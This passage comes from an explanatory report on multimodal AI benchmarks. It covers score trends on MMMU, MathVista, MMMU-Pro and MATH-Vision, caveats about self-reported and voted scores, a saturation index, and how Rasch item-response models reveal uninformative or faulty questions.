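- **MMMU:** better than a senior with a textbook, in the senior's own subject.

Yue and colleagues point out that no one has worked out which MMMU score corresponds to the top tenth of skilled adults, so they consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for expert-level AI.

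### The scores, year by year

The table gives a leading score from each year, which is not always the highest.

| Year | MathVista (testmini) | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MATH-Vision (3,040 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 49.9% (GPT-4V) | 59% (Gemini Ultra) | – | – |
| 2024 | 63.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 69.1% (GPT-4o) | 51.9% (GPT-4o) | 30.4% (GPT-4o) |
| 2025 | 86.8% (o3) | 84.2% (GPT-5) | 81.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 73.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
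| 2026 | – | 86.0% (Qwen 3.6 Plus) | 84.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol, with tools) | – |

Scores on MATH-Vision rose the most, by 43 points in about a year. MMMU scores rose by 15 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but by only 1.8 points from August 2025 to April 2026. That is a difference of 16 questions if the scores are for the 900-question validation set.

The scores in the MMMU-Pro column come from different settings. GPT-4o's 51.9% is the official average of the standard and vision-only settings, Gemini 3 Pro's score is for a single setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol had access to tools. These differences are far too small to explain the rise from 2024 to 2026, but the tools could easily explain the 3.6-point rise from 2025 to 2026.

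The MathVista score for o3 comes from the model directory LLM Stats, and the MMMU scores for GPT-5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus come from a similar directory, AI Stats. Both mostly collect scores that developers publish for their own models. LLM Stats classes 34 of its 36 MathVista scores as self-reported and none as verified. It doesn't specify which subset of MathVista was used, although testmini is the usual choice.

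AI Stats also fills gaps by copying scores between related models. It lists an MMMU score of 72.2% for GPT-4o Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and 70.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which can't take images. The site labels these scores as inferred, and they don't measure the performance of the models named.

Other notes in the directory record how many attempts a model had at each question. GPT-5's 84.2% is for one attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's 80.7% is an average over five attempts, which makes the score steadier without raising it. The 78% for xAI's Grok 3 Beta is labeled "Cons@64", meaning that the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer counted.

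Voting can raise a score a lot. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model picks the right option in 40% of attempts and each of the three wrong options in 20%. If it makes 64 attempts at each question, the right option is the most common answer about 95% of the time, so voting raises its score on these questions from 40% to about 95%. Voting lowers the score on questions where the model picks a particular wrong answer most often, but these losses are usually smaller than the gains. Grok 3 Beta's score would therefore probably be lower under GPT-5's rules.

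Scores also vary by model version. OpenAI reported 69.1% for GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024, and AI Stats lists 72.2% for the version released that August. The difference is 28 questions on the validation set.

### Which tests developers still report

Apart from the copied rows, the latest MMMU scores in AI Stats for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are for models released in 2025. The 2026 entries come from Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and three Qwen 3.5 models score above 82%, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro scores 85.4%. On MathVista, the highest score in LLM Stats is still that of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

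Of the four tests, only MMMU-Pro has a score in the table for an American flagship model of 2026. This suggests that the leading American companies have moved from MMMU to MMMU-Pro and stopped reporting MathVista. The evidence is indirect, because a directory may lack a score that a company published.

MathVista and MATH-Vision remain common in research on small open models. *H-OPD* and the Innovator-VL paper both report results on them in 2026, and such models score low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

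### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are close but below that level, the benchmark is "stagnated", and better models may spread the scores out again. Reaching human level is not a condition for saturation, because models can outscore people and still differ clearly from one another.

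Akhtar and colleagues turn this into an index between 0 and 1. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if the benchmark had √n questions instead of n, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, and more often in older ones. Keeping the test answers private made little difference.

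Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks with pictures, but their index can be calculated for MMMU. Without the copied rows, the five best scores in AI Stats run from 86.0% down to 83.9%, a gap of 2.1 points. If all five are for the 900-question validation set, the standard error is 9.2 points, R is 0.23 and the index, S, is 0.95. Akhtar and colleagues call anything from 0.9 up "very high" saturation.

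With the actual 900 questions, the standard error is 1.7 points and S is 0.21, which counts as "low". The category therefore depends heavily on the square root. When Akhtar and colleagues varied it, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. An ordinary significance test is more useful here. The 2.1-point gap is smaller than the 3.3 points needed to be 95% confident of a difference, so the validation set can't reliably distinguish even the first of these models from the fifth.

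### What item-level results add

To see which questions still separate models, researchers need each model's result on each question, not just its overall percentage. Stanford's release for MathVista testmini has these results for 96% of the pairings of its 263 models and 1,000 questions. According to AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, the models' replies come from OpenVLMRecords, a public collection of model outputs, and the release includes the extracted answers and the original pictures. Anyone can therefore run a paired test on two of the models, or check whether a model's errors come from one kind of question.

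The same source has replies from 253 models to 1,050 MMMU questions, but AIMS's *MMMU_DEV_VAL* doesn't grade the individual replies. Researchers have to score them first, and the results will depend on their scoring rule.

The Rasch model, which predicts each answer from the tested model's ability minus the question's difficulty, explains why easy questions stop being useful. The table compares two strong models, with abilities of 3 and 4, on two kinds of question.

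| Question difficulty | Weaker model (ability 3) | Stronger model (ability 4) | Gap | Questions needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points | About 280 |
| 3.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points | About 30 |

The last column gives the number of questions at which the expected gap reaches the 95% margin of error. Questions that both models almost always get right are about nine times less efficient at separating them, and questions far too hard for both are just as uninformative. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, an online introduction to this family of methods, points out that a question is useless for comparing models if they all pass it or all fail it. It also describes statistical models that give each question a second number, its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The Rasch model assumes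 that discrimination is the same for all questions.

A question can be too easy for the leading models and still distinguish between weaker ones. The Stanford lab marks MathVista as not saturated but doesn't define the term. Its 263 models probably vary widely in ability, so most questions will distinguish between some of them. But testmini may not distinguish between two models that both score around 87%. Each would miss only about 130 questions, and the 49 age-gap questions could be a large share of those. If o3 missed all 49, they made up 37% of its errors.

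AIMS marks its *Terminal-Bench*, a test of agents that work in a command line, as saturated. Of the 192 systems tested, 22 got the same result on every question. The Rasch model can't assign such a system a finite ability, because a perfect score fits any sufficiently high ability equally well.

### What a single score assumes

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that reporting one percentage for a model amounts to assuming the Rasch model. Suppose two models have the same total and the same answers, except that one solved question A and the other solved question B. If the total contains all the information about ability, this difference must not favour either model. That requires the odds of solving A to be the same multiple of the odds of solving B for every model, strong or weak, which is exactly the property the Rasch model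 has.

The Rasch model doesn't fit MathVista well. Crowd workers scored 73.0% on the word problems and 48.4% on the geometry, while Bard scored 29.6% and 47.1%. Part of this reversal comes from guessing, which the Rasch model ignores and which helps much more in geometry, where most questions are multiple choice. But the questions that were hard for Bard clearly differed from those that were hard for the crowd workers.

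Truong and colleagues use the same reasoning to find faulty questions. If the Rasch model holds, models that do well overall should do better on each question. A question that strong models tend to miss and weak models tend to get right may have a wrong reference answer. Experts checked the most suspicious questions in nine benchmarks and confirmed that up to 84% of them were flawed. Correcting faulty questions in GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third last to second place.

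This method would need care on MathVista, because a valid question can fail the check. For example, if stronger models more often decline to guess people's ages, the age-gap questions would look faulty even where the reference answers are right.

The Rasch model can also place multimodal models on a scale made for people. *PISA-Bench* (2025) uses questions from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. It estimates a model's ability from its answers to the questions that have published difficulty values, then converts the estimate to the PISA scale. This gives a much better-defined human comparison than ten students or a group of crowd workers. But few questions have published difficulties, so *PISA-Bench* treats the results as indicative. It also limits ability estimates to between −3 and 3, or roughly 200 to 800 PISA points, so models that reach the upper limit get the same score even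 if their abilities differ.
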